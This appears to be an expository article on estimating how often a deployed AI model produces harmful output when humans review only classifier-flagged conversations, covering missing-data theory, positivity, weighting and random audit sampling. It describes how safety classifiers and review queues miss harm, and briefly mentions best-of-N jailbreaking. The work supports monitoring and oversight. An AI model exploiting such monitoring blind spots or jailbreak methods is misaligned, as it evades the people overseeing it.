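# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful output when only flagged conversations are reviewed

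## The review queue and the rate to be estimated

The harmful-output rate of a deployed AI model is the share of all its conversations, in a stated period and product, in which the model's output breaks a stated policy. Survey statisticians and online platforms call this rate prevalence. A company needs it to judge whether a new model behaves worse than the old one, or whether a safeguard is working. People read very few of the conversations, and mostly those that a machine has already flagged as suspicious, so they can't find the rate simply by counting. Estimating it is a difficult missing-data problem because nearly every conversation lacks a human label, and whether a conversation has one depends largely on whether it was flagged.

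### From output to log entry

A user writes, the model answers, and one or more classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) process the exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers built from Claude models, each designed to detect a particular type of violation during the conversation. A classifier typically produces a score. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook had a separate classifier for each group of policies, and that each score was between 0 and 1 and represented the probability of a violation.

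The company sets a threshold for the score, and conversations above it are flagged and sent to the review queue. The rule can be more complex than a single cutoff. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a mental-health chatbot called Ash by running a language-model judge four times on each session. One positive run was enough to flag a session in their September 2025 batch, but they required three in December.

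A person then reviews the flagged conversation. At Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, authorized employees may assess flagged content and confirm or correct the classification, following written guidelines. The reviewer's verdict is the human label. The log entry for a reviewed conversation now holds a score, a flag and a label, while the entry for an unflagged conversation has no label.

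Staff cannot simply read unflagged conversations to fill in the missing labels. Human reviewers at Microsoft can open prompts and outputs only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern of use. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, sets a similar rule for business customers who use its most capable models and whose data it previously did not retain. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and human review needs a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. On its consumer products, it keeps the inputs and outputs of flagged chats for up to two years. An analyst who decides in the autumn to look for harmful conversations the classifier missed in the spring may therefore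 find that only the flagged ones remain.

For some traffic, the provider never gets a human label. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which staff receive the category and severity of an alert but cannot see the customer's content, except for images of apparent child sexual abuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends flags to the customer, whose own staff review them. A rate that a provider computes from its own queue therefore excludes these customers, and the provider should say so when reporting it.

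### What to count

The definition above counts conversations. Counting model turns or users is also defensible, but gives a different rate. Suppose that 1,000,000 conversations contain 5,000,000 model turns, and that 5,000 of the conversations contain exactly one harmful turn each and the rest contain none. The rate is 0.5% of conversations and 0.1% of turns. If those 5,000 conversations came from 2,000 of the product's 100,000 users, the rate is 2% of users.

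Published rates differ by similar factors depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages, and heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot in 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but their definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, and the message figure also includes implicit signs of ideation.

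These figures all describe the user's state, whereas a harmful-output rate measures how often the model responded harmfully. Harmful responses can be far rarer. In the Ash audit, clinicians confirmed 80 sessions with suicidal or self-harm content that the product's safety classifier had missed, and the chatbot failed to supply crisis resources in three of them.

Counting turns works well when a single answer can violate the policy, but poorly when a failure develops gradually. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, and has noted that signals of risk may be scattered across messages. Some misuse extends beyond a single conversation. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gives, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. The choice of unit determines whether this counts as one harmful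 event or several hundred attempts.

A careful measurement states both its unit and its coverage. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) reported rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT. Their automated graders labeled only the last assistant turn, so misbehavior three turns earlier would not count. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, programmatic access, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached, and said that their production estimates best represent the remaining conversations.

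Social media companies can also weight by exposure. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) points out that Facebook draws its sample from "content seen", so a post with a large audience counts for more than one that nobody opened. This weighting changes little for private chats, which usually have one reader, but it would matter for a model whose answers go out to the public.

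From here on the unit is the conversation, and a conversation is harmful if at least one model turn in it breaks the policy.

### One million conversations

Suppose a company logs 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Its classifier flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers read all 10,000 and confirm 4,000 as harmful. We assume here that the reviewers' labels are correct, and discuss label error later, with random samples.

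It is easy to confuse three figures that people might quote from this month:

- Precision, the share of flagged conversations that reviewers confirm as harmful, is 4,000 out of 10,000, or 40%.
- The confirmed-harmful share of all conversations is 4,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.4%.
- The harmful-output rate is the number of all harmful conversations, flagged or not, out of 1,000,000. Nobody knows it.

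The 40% describes only the review queue and can't be used as an estimate for the whole product, because the classifier picked those conversations for looking bad. The 0.4% is a more plausible estimate because it has the right denominator, but its numerator includes only the harm that reviewers found, so it equals the harmful-output rate only if the classifier missed nothing.

A good classifier can still have low precision when harm is rare. The 6,000 false alarms in the queue come from roughly 990,000 harmless conversations, so the classifier wrongly flags only about 0.6% of them, yet these false alarms make up most of the queue. OpenAI compares the situation to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

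To separate what the company knows from what it does not, split the total by flag. Write *f* for the flagged share of conversations, *p* for precision, and *q* for the harm rate among unflagged conversations. Then

harmful-output rate = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

and with the month's numbers,

harmful-output rate = 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99*q* = 0.004 + 0.99*q*.

The log gives every term in this identity except *q*. Recall, the share of all harmful conversations that the classifier flagged, also depends on *q* and equals 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.99*q*).

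| Harm rate among unflagged conversations (*q*) | Harmful but unflagged | All harmful | Harmful-output rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 4,990 | 0.499% | 80% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 13,900 | 1.39% | 29% |

Every row fits the company's records equally well. The rate more than triples from top to bottom, while the queue, the labels and the precision stay the same. Small changes in *q* have this effect because the unflagged group is 99 times as large as the flagged one. Recall drops to one half when *q* reaches about 0.4%. At that point the classifier still discriminates very well, since a flagged conversation is about 100 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, but half of the harmful conversations are never reviewed.

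General experience doesn't settle the value of *q* either. Torabi and colleagues worked with Facebook policies violated by roughly one item in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If *q* were one in 10,000 here, the classifier would have missed 99 harmful conversations and the 0.4% would be nearly right. But that figure comes from social network posts under other policies, and there is no particular reason to expect a chatbot's unflagged traffic to match it.

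Dividing the confirmed share by recall gives the total rate without *q*. For example, a confirmed share of 0.4% and a recall of 0.8 give a total rate of 0.5%. Wei and colleagues use the same relation to obtain recall, dividing the number of violations a platform acted on by the estimated number of all violations. But each calculation requires the result of the other, and a company with labels only from its queue knows neither recall nor the total rate. A recall figure from a test set is not a substitute unless the harmful examples in that set resemble the harmful conversations in live traffic, including the ones the classifier tends to miss.

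### Why the count of confirmed cases can rise

Companies often publish counts, and a reader naturally takes a rising count for rising harm. Wei and colleagues object that when takedowns of hate speech go up, the cause may be more hate speech, more moderation or a change of policy. The running example shows how hard it can be to tell such causes apart. Suppose that *q* was 0.1% in the first month, and that the next month, again with 1,000,000 conversations, brings 4,800 confirmed cases instead of 4,000. Here are three ways to get there:

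| | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision | Recall | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 80% | 0.499% |
| More harm, same classifier | 10,800 | 4,800 | 44% | 80% | 0.599% |
| Lower threshold, same harm | 20,000 | 4,800 | 24% | 96% | 0.499% |
| Better classifier, same harm | 10,000 | 4,800 | 48% | 96% | 0.499% |

The company can see the columns for flags, confirmed cases and precision, but not the last two. It can recognize a lower threshold because it made the change itself and precision fell. More harm and a better classifier are harder to distinguish because both raise the count and the precision. If a company retrains its classifier in a month when users also change their habits, it cannot tell from the queue alone how much of the increase came from each.

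These changes occur in real systems. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new detector for images of child sexual abuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. Precision would about double with no change in the amount of abuse. The same improvement in the running example would give 5,200 flags, 4,000 confirmed cases and a precision of 77%.

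The Ash audit shows the effect of a stricter threshold, although its two batches also came from different months. Flags fell from 576 in the September batch to 224 in the December batch, each of 10,000 sessions. Clinicians read only the flagged sessions that the safety classifier had missed, which numbered 276 in September and 68 in December. They confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in 45 and 35 of these, so the confirmed share rose from 16% to 51%. Someone who saw only the confirmed counts would report a fall of more than a fifth. Some of that fall may be real, but the stricter threshold would have lowered the count anyway.

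Reporting practice can change counts even more. OpenAI sent 947 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation (NCMEC) in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fourfold over a year. Reports rose 79-fold, but the pieces of content they concerned rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, so even the growth rate depends on the unit. OpenAI cautions that several reports may concern the same user or the same piece of content. Platforms' reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a law that widened what platforms must report. None of these counts comes with the number of conversations or uploads behind it. Neither does the count of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement that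 OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, criticizes for lacking a baseline. Even with a denominator, each count would only give a rate equivalent to the 0.4%, and *q* would still be unknown.

Any estimate of *q* has to rely on labels from outside the queue or on an assumption that connects the unflagged conversations to the flagged ones. How far we can rely on such an assumption depends on three questions. The first is when the review process is ignorable, meaning that the recorded data account for who was reviewed and we don't need to model the flagging. Roughly, it is ignorable when labels are missing at random (among conversations with the same recorded data, review is unrelated to harm) and positivity holds (every kind of conversation had some chance of review). The second is what the company must log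 for an adjustment to meet those conditions. The third is how wrong the adjusted rate can be if flagging or review depended on context that was never logged, such as a tip from another user.

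## When missing-data theory lets the review queue be ignored

A company can try to learn about *q*, the harm rate among unflagged conversations, by modeling both how conversations reach its reviewers and how often they are harmful. The review process is often hard to model, and statisticians have long asked when they can leave such a model out. They still use the conditions Rubin (1976) set out in *Inference and Missing Data*, which concern why labels are missing rather than how many are. A company can therefore estimate its harm rate well with labels for 1% of its conversations, or badly with labels for half of them, depending on why the rest are unlabeled.

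For each conversation, *X* stands for the recorded data, such as the classifier's score, the language and the date. *R* is 1 if a reviewer labeled the conversation and 0 if not. *Y* is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if not. The log holds *X* and *R* for every conversation, but *Y* only where *R* is 1.

### Why a label is missing

Labels are missing completely at random if neither the recorded data nor harm affects the chance of review:

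P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1).

If a company picks conversations for review at random, the harm rate among them estimates the overall rate without adjustment. The review queue in the running example is not a random sample, because all 10,000 reviewed conversations have high scores and the other 990,000 have lower ones.

Missing at random is a confusing name for a weaker condition. The chance of review may depend on the recorded data, but not on harm once we know the recorded data:

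P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*).

High-scoring conversations may reach reviewers a thousand times as often as low-scoring ones, as long as harmful conversations are no more likely to be reviewed than harmless ones with the same *X*.

If reviewed conversations are more likely to be harmful than unreviewed ones with the same log entries, the labels are missing not at random. Suppose a user's complaint sends a conversation to the queue, but the log doesn't record the complaint. That conversation is then more likely to be both reviewed and harmful than one with identical log entries and no complaint. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors order tests based on information that a model never receives. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that models that ranked tested heart patients well did worse than chance on untested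 ones.

Lenders are familiar with all three situations, because they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan. As *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) explains, repayment records would be missing completely at random only if the lender accepted people at random. They are missing at random if acceptance depends only on attributes recorded in the lender's data. This condition can fail when staff overrule the scorecard because of something the data omits, such as a court judgment for debt.

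An analyst can show that labels are not missing completely at random by comparing the recorded data of reviewed and unreviewed conversations in the log. Testing whether labels are missing at random would require comparing harm in reviewed and unreviewed conversations with the same *X*, which is impossible because the unreviewed ones have no labels.

*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that statisticians have used the term in two senses. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The difference once led two statisticians to disagree about a dataset with no missing values. One called it missing at random, and the other objected that the chance of observing a value had depended on that value. A company that publishes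 a confidence interval with its monthly rate needs the condition to hold in the stronger sense, because the interval describes how the method would perform over many repetitions, in which reviewers would have seen other conversations.

### What ignorability does and does not give

Rubin's result is easiest to see in the likelihood, which is the probability of the logged data treated as a function of the unknown parameters. Let θ stand for the parameters that govern harm given *X*, and φ for those that govern review. A reviewed conversation contributes its probability of review times the probability of its label. An unreviewed conversation contributes only its probability of going unreviewed. Its label could be 0 or 1, but under missing at random the review probability is the same either way, and the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1. Multiplying over all conversations gives

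likelihood = (review terms, containing only φ) × (labels of reviewed conversations, containing only θ).

Only the right-hand factor depends on θ, so an analyst estimating harm can drop the other factor and does not need to model the review process.

This argument also needs θ and φ to be distinct. *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* (Little, Rubin and Zangeneh, 2017) describes this as having "no a priori ties" between them. Formally, the joint parameter space must be the product of the two separate spaces, so that learning φ rules out no value of θ (*A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, 2018). If the data are missing at random and the parameters are distinct, the review process is ignorable for likelihood and Bayesian inference. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring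 it always gives correct likelihood and Bayesian inferences.

Distinctness would fail if a company lowered its threshold whenever it expected more harm, because the threshold would then carry information about the rate of harm. *Decision-Target Reversal under Informative Label Missingness* (Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan, 2026) studies a related case, in which labels are missing most often where the classifier is least certain. The labels are missing at random given the features, but the rule for missingness shares parameters with the classifier. The pattern of missing labels therefore carries information about the classifier, sometimes enough for a partly labeled sample to yield a better classifier than a fully labeled one. Ignoring the pattern wastes that information, but a correctly specified model of harm stays unbiased in large samples. It is more serious if labels are not missing at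 random, because the estimate can then be biased however much data the company collects.

Neither of these conditions requires positivity, the separate condition that every kind of conversation has some chance of being reviewed. Under ignorability, the analyst can leave out a model of the review process, but the remaining data may still not determine the harmful-output rate. If reviewers never see a certain kind of conversation, its harm rate does not appear in the likelihood, so every value of that rate fits the data equally well.

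### The conditional estimate

The harmful-output rate is E[*Y*], the average of *Y* over all conversations. To express it in terms of quantities in the log, first split it by the recorded data:

(1) E[*Y*] = Σ P(*X* = *x*) × E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

(2) E[*Y*] = Σ P(*X* = *x*) × E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *R* = 1]

The sums run over all values *x* that occur. Line 1 is true of any data, since it averages the group averages. Line 2 replaces each group's overall harm rate with the rate among its reviewed members, and missing at random makes the two rates equal. Positivity, which requires P(*R* = 1 | *X* = *x*) to be above zero for every *x* that occurs, guarantees that each group has reviewed members to average over.

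Line 2 is the conditional estimate. The weights P(*X* = *x*) come from all conversations, so the log must record *X* for the unreviewed ones too. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) give the same derivation for the effects of medical treatments in *Positivity* and stress that the replacement step relies on both assumptions jointly. They also assume a link between recorded outcomes and the outcomes of interest, which here corresponds to assuming that reviewers label correctly.

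An equivalent form weights each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of review. Write π(*x*) for P(*R* = 1 | *X* = *x*). Then

E[*RY* / π(*X*) | *X*] = E[*R* | *X*] × E[*Y* | *X*] / π(*X*) = E[*Y* | *X*].

If data are missing at random, the average of *RY* given *X* is the product of the averages of *R* and *Y* given *X*. Positivity allows division by π(*X*), which cancels E[*R* | *X*] because the two are equal. Averaging over *X* then gives the harmful-output rate again. In this calculation, a reviewed conversation that had a one-in-ten chance of review counts as ten conversations.

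To see both forms at work, suppose the company in the running example reviews all 10,000 flagged conversations and also draws some of the others by lot, more often where the score is higher:

| Score | Conversations | Chance of review | Reviewed | Confirmed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1 in 90 | 10,000 | 1 |

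The raw harm rate among the 29,000 reviewed conversations is 14%, which is far too high an estimate for all traffic because the company chose so many conversations with high scores. The conditional estimate multiplies each group's share of the traffic by its harm rate and adds the results: 0.01 × 40% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.499%. The inverse-probability form gives 4,000 × 1 + 90 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 4,990 harmful conversations, again 0.499% of the traffic.

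The two forms agree exactly here because there are few groups and the company knows each group's chance of review. They can differ when *X* is too detailed to sort conversations into simple groups, because the conditional form then needs a model of harm and the weighted form needs a model of review.

The table also shows that the estimate is fragile in the low-score group, where the single harmful conversation counts as 90. If the sample from that group had contained none, the estimated total would have been 4,900, and with three it would have been 5,170.

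Zivich and colleagues distinguish stochastic from deterministic failures of positivity, and a group with no reviewed conversations could be either. Suppose no conversation in Icelandic was reviewed this month. If the company samples from all languages, the gap arose by chance and the failure is stochastic, so a larger sample or a model that borrows information from similar groups can help. If the rule excludes Icelandic, the failure is deterministic, and collecting more data under the same rule will never fill the gap. The counts are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the rule, which a company that wrote its own flagging rule does.

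Flexible machine-learning methods do not solve this problem. In an example from the same paper, a random forest estimated the weights for a small dataset with an empty group. When each final branch of its trees had to contain at least five people, the calculation could divide by zero. With a minimum of ten, the estimates resembled those of a logistic model, but only because the restriction made up for the missing data.

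### A hard threshold

Suppose the threshold in the company's actual queue is a score of 0.8, so reviewers read every conversation at or above 0.8 and no others. If the log contains the score, missing at random holds, because the score completely determines whether a conversation is reviewed and harm has no further influence. If the company also sets the threshold without reference to the harm rate, the review process is ignorable in Rubin's sense.

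Yet positivity fails for 99% of the conversations. For example, the conditional estimate at a score of 0.42 requires the average label of reviewed conversations with that score, but none were reviewed.

Leaving the score out of *X* restores positivity, but missing at random no longer holds. With no recorded data in *X*, all conversations form a single group with a 1% chance of review, so positivity is satisfied. But the conditional estimate of the harmful-output rate is then just the precision of the queue, 40%.

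When the analysis includes the score, the data do not determine the rate of harmful output. The table gives two possible relations between score and harm that agree on every conversation reviewers read.

| Score | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful, steep curve | Harmful, long-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4,000 | all | 3,700 (92.5%) | 3,700 (92.5%) |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 6,000 | all | 300 (5%) | 300 (5%) |
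| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20,000 | none | 80 (0.4%) | 800 (4%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40,000 | none | 16 (0.04%) | 800 (2%) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 130,000 | none | 3 (0.002%) | 780 (0.6%) |
| 0 to 0.2 | 800,000 | none | 0 | 590 (0.07%) |
| All unflagged | 990,000 | none | 99 (0.01%) | 2,970 (0.3%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,099 (0.41%) | 6,970 (0.70%) |

Both curves are plausible, since harm becomes less common as the score falls. The steep curve describes a classifier that catches nearly all harm, with 98% recall. The long-tailed curve describes one with 57% recall, which misses a whole style of harmful conversation, perhaps because users phrase their requests in coded language.

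### Extrapolating below the threshold

Analysts often fit a curve to the reviewed conversations and extend it to the rest. The usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome is a logistic curve, which makes the log-odds of harm a straight line in the score. A curve drawn through the midpoints of the two flagged bands falls so fast that it implies only about six harmful conversations below the threshold, which makes the estimated overall rate 0.40%.

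Suppose another 0.3% of conversations are harmful for reasons unrelated to the score. A logistic curve plus this constant can pass through the same two points exactly, and it gives a total of 0.70%. The analyst who reports 0.40% has assumed that the constant is zero. Finer score bands might reveal such a constant just above 0.8, but they would give no evidence on whether it persists, grows or vanishes below 0.8.

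In *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) simulated how far such an extension can go wrong. Their simulated trial of HIV drugs admitted only people with a CD4 count (a measure of immune cells) of 300 or less, and they used it to estimate the drugs' average effect in a population without that limit. In both versions of the simulation, the effect rose in a straight line with CD4 count up to 300.

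In the version where the line continued, extrapolation was about 1% off, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 95% of 1,000 runs. In the other version, the effect leveled off above 300 and later declined. Extrapolation overstated it by 22%, and the intervals contained the true effect in only 7% of runs. The intervals were almost equally wide in both versions, at 27.5 and 28.1 cells, so an analyst could not have detected the error from their width. Confidence intervals of this kind measure the uncertainty from a limited sample, and they are calculated on the assumption that the curve's shape is correct.

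These researchers say that extrapolating is equivalent to assuming "with certainty" that the fitted model also holds where there are no data. In their real application, 71% of the women in the target population had CD4 counts within the range the trial covered. The review queue covers only 1% of the conversations, so an estimate based on it depends far more on that assumption.

Economists face the same problem when a school admits everyone above a cutoff. Rokkanen notes in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* that without stronger assumptions, nothing can be said about the school's effect on applicants away from the cutoff. In *Wanna Get Away?*, Angrist and Rokkanen tried extending fitted curves away from the cutoff for applicants to Boston's exam schools, but the results were either noisy or not very robust. They then used other predictors of the students' outcomes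 and assumed that the admission score was ignorable among students alike on those predictors. That approach is poorly suited to a harm classifier's score. The classifier was trained to predict harm, so its score would probably still help predict harm among conversations with the same language and date.

In consumer credit, inferring how rejected applicants would have repaid is called reject inference. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) lists extrapolation from accepted applicants among its methods. *Fighting Sampling Bias* repeats the common defense that logistic regression needs no correction when labels are missing at random. This is true if the logistic formula is right for everyone, but the lender can't check that for the applicants it rejected because it has no repayment records for them. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes 9,780 applications to a German bank,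 which had outcomes only for the 4,000 it accepted (about 40%), of whom 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data do not identify what the correction is supposed to correct for.

A Bayesian model makes the dependence on assumptions easier to see. Torabi and colleagues divide Facebook's scores into bands and start from a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs before any labels arrive. In a band without labels, the estimate is simply the prior. Their simpler model uses a symmetric prior with a mean of 50%, which distorts the estimate little as long as every band has labels, and they chose the number of bands to ensure this. If the same model were applied to the hard-threshold queue with five equal bands, four bands would have no labels. The model would therefore estimate that half of the conversations in those bands are harmful, which would put the overall harmful-output rate near 50%.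 A logistic curve's estimate of 0.40% is more believable, but it also uses no labels from below the threshold.

Even the modest assumption that harm never becomes more common as scores fall may not hold. The same researchers warn that the harm rate often rises and falls across a classifier's range of scores.

### Selective labels without hidden factors

In machine learning, data have selective labels when a decision determines whether the true outcome becomes known. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on release only by releasing the defendant. Much of the worry about such data concerns hidden factors, such as a defendant's demeanor in court. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without hidden factors, because some kinds of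 cases have no chance of being labeled (a violation of positivity).

Their reason is that the person deciding which cases get labeled is trying to predict the same outcome that the label would reveal. When experts are confident that a case belongs to the class they don't follow up, none of them follows up, so cases like it never get labeled. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model has no chance to learn what they do when released. Inverse-probability weighting cannot help because there are no labeled cases to weight, so any prediction for this group is extrapolation.

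The researchers examined 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. When they altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed a large set of cases, a model trained only on investigated cases did not generalize to the dismissed ones. In the real data the problem was small, because few calls could be predicted with near certainty to be dismissed.

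This last result limits how far the argument applies to human decisions, but it strengthens the case against an automated threshold. Many kinds of call have at least some chance of being investigated because call workers have doubts and differ from one another. When a fixed threshold is applied to a fixed score, cases that don't meet the threshold have no chance of being investigated.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose treating experts' consistent dismissals as true negative labels. Applied to the review queue, this counts every unflagged conversation as harmless, so *q* is zero and the estimate is the confirmed share of 0.4%. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues later acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that one cannot tell from observed decisions alone whether experts agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.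 The method may suit a field where experts have good independent grounds for their confidence, but it is circular for a company trying to find out what its classifier misses.

### Four review queues compared

Whether a company can recover its total rate therefore depends mainly on which conversations had a chance of review. Here are four ways to run the queue, all with the score in the log:

| Review queue | Missing at random | Positivity | Total harmful-output rate |
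|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold, all flags reviewed | Yes | No | Cannot be recovered |
| Hard threshold, random subset of flags reviewed | Yes | No | Cannot be recovered |
| All flags plus a random sample of all conversations | Yes | Yes | Can be recovered |
| Chance of review rises with the score and is never zero | Yes, if the company draws by lot | Yes | Can be recovered |

Reviewing a random subset of flags saves work with little loss of accuracy. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations and confirm 800 as harmful, the company can estimate a precision of 40%, give or take about two percentage points, and hence about 4,000 harmful conversations in the queue. But the sample includes only flagged conversations, so it doesn't improve the estimate of *q*, and a report that mentions "a random sample of reviewed conversations" may mislead readers.

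If the company also reviews a random sample of all conversations, it needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, and missing at random holds by design because the random draw doesn't depend on harm. Suppose it draws 10,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations. About 9,900 of these will be unflagged. Reviewers should find about one harmful conversation among them under the steep curve and about 30 under the long-tailed curve, so even a sample this small would usually be enough to distinguish the two. If they find ten harmful unflagged conversations, each represents 100, and the total is 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000, or 0.50%. The 95% interval, which reflects only sampling error, is roughly 0.45% to 0.58%.

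Raising the chance of review with the score generally makes better use of reviewers' time, as in the worked example with three score groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a design for social media posts, with a minimum chance of review above zero even for posts with no score.

The floor must not be too low, however. If it were one in 100,000, positivity would technically hold, but each harmful conversation reviewed with that probability would count as 100,000 conversations and add ten percentage points to the estimated rate. In most months reviewers would find no such conversation, and the estimate would be too low.

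This design also requires the company to draw the sample at random and record each conversation's inclusion probability, the chance it had of entering the sample. Reviewers who choose conversations themselves may also open high-scoring ones more often without ruling out the others. The analyst then has to estimate the inclusion probabilities from the log, and missing at random holds only if the log records everything that both influenced the reviewers' choices and is related to harm.

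## What must be logged for conditioning to work

The conditional estimate works only if the log records every variable that affected a conversation's chance of review and is related to harm. A company can't make up for a missing variable by reviewing more conversations under the same rules.

### Account history

Suppose one score band holds 100,000 conversations, and reviewers are more likely to select those from accounts with past violations. Within each type of account, they select conversations without regard to harm.

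| Accounts | Conversations | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past violations | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) | 10,000 | 500 (5%) |
| No past violations | 80,000 | 400 (0.5%) | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) |
| Whole band | 100,000 | 1,400 (1.4%) | 14,000 | 520 (3.7%) |

Accounts with past violations produced 20% of the conversations in the band but 71% of the reviewed ones. Their conversations were harmful 5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for other accounts. If the log includes account history, an analyst can weight these rates by each group's share of all conversations in the band and get the correct estimate, 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%, or 1,400 harmful conversations. Without account history, the analyst would apply the 3.7% rate among reviewed conversations to the whole band and report about 3,714.

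A short formula gives the size of the error. Let π be a group's chance of review and *h* its harm rate. The harm rate among reviewed conversations is E[π*h*] / E[π], so

error = E[π*h*] / E[π] − E[*h*] = Cov(π, *h*) / E[π].

In this example, dividing the covariance (0.00324) by the average chance of review (0.14) gives an error of 2.3 percentage points. The covariance is zero if every group has the same chance of review or the same harm rate, so the rule covers only variables related to both. If reviewers are more likely to read conversations from the less harmful group, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low. Doubling both groups' chances of review doubles the covariance and the average, so the estimate would still be 3.7% with twice as many reviewers.

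Companies use account history in this way. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes metrics on users and customers who violate the company's policies, and reviews triggered by "rules and thresholds that we continually refine."

### Accounts that a watch list misses

A platform may also decide in advance whose traffic to watch. *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (Liu, 2026) examined this choice using 945,987 replies to 384 social media accounts. An automated classification had flagged 19,152 of the replies (2.02%) as abusive. The study compared two lists of 25 accounts, one ranked by the number of flagged replies and the other by the percentage of each account's replies that were flagged, smoothed so that a few replies could not dominate a small account's rate.

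| | Ranked by count | Ranked by rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all flagged replies covered | 75.56% | 5.04% |
| Flagged share of the listed accounts' replies | 2.27% | 7.13% |
| Identity attacks as a share of flagged replies | 1.94% | 18.01% |

The count-based list included only one of the 25 accounts on the rate-based list. Accounts on the rate-based list received about 540 replies each on average, compared with about 25,500 for those on the count-based list. A platform that watched only the count-based list would estimate the overall flag rate at 2.27%, fairly close to the actual 2.02%, but would learn little about small accounts where a high proportion of replies are abusive. It would also see a different mix of abuse.

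The small overlap alone does not show that accounts differ in their underlying rates. When Liu simulated accounts with identical flag probabilities within each of eight groups, the lists shared only half an account on average. A better test splits each account's replies at random, builds the lists from one half and compares their flag rates on the other. In that test, the rate-based list had a flag rate of 4.98%, compared with 2.69% for the count-based list. The rate-based list had no such advantage in the simulated accounts.

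Data on replies to UK election candidates gave weaker results. The lists shared eight of 25 accounts, and with matched quotas for party and gender, the rate-based list's advantage was only 8.5%. When lists built from earlier days were tested on later days with the same quotas, the rate-based list did slightly worse at all three cutoff dates. An account's past rate can therefore be a poor guide to its next month, so a log should record when and why each account joined a watch list. These figures count only replies that a classifier flagged, so neither list's coverage includes abuse the classifier missed.

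### The score and its settings

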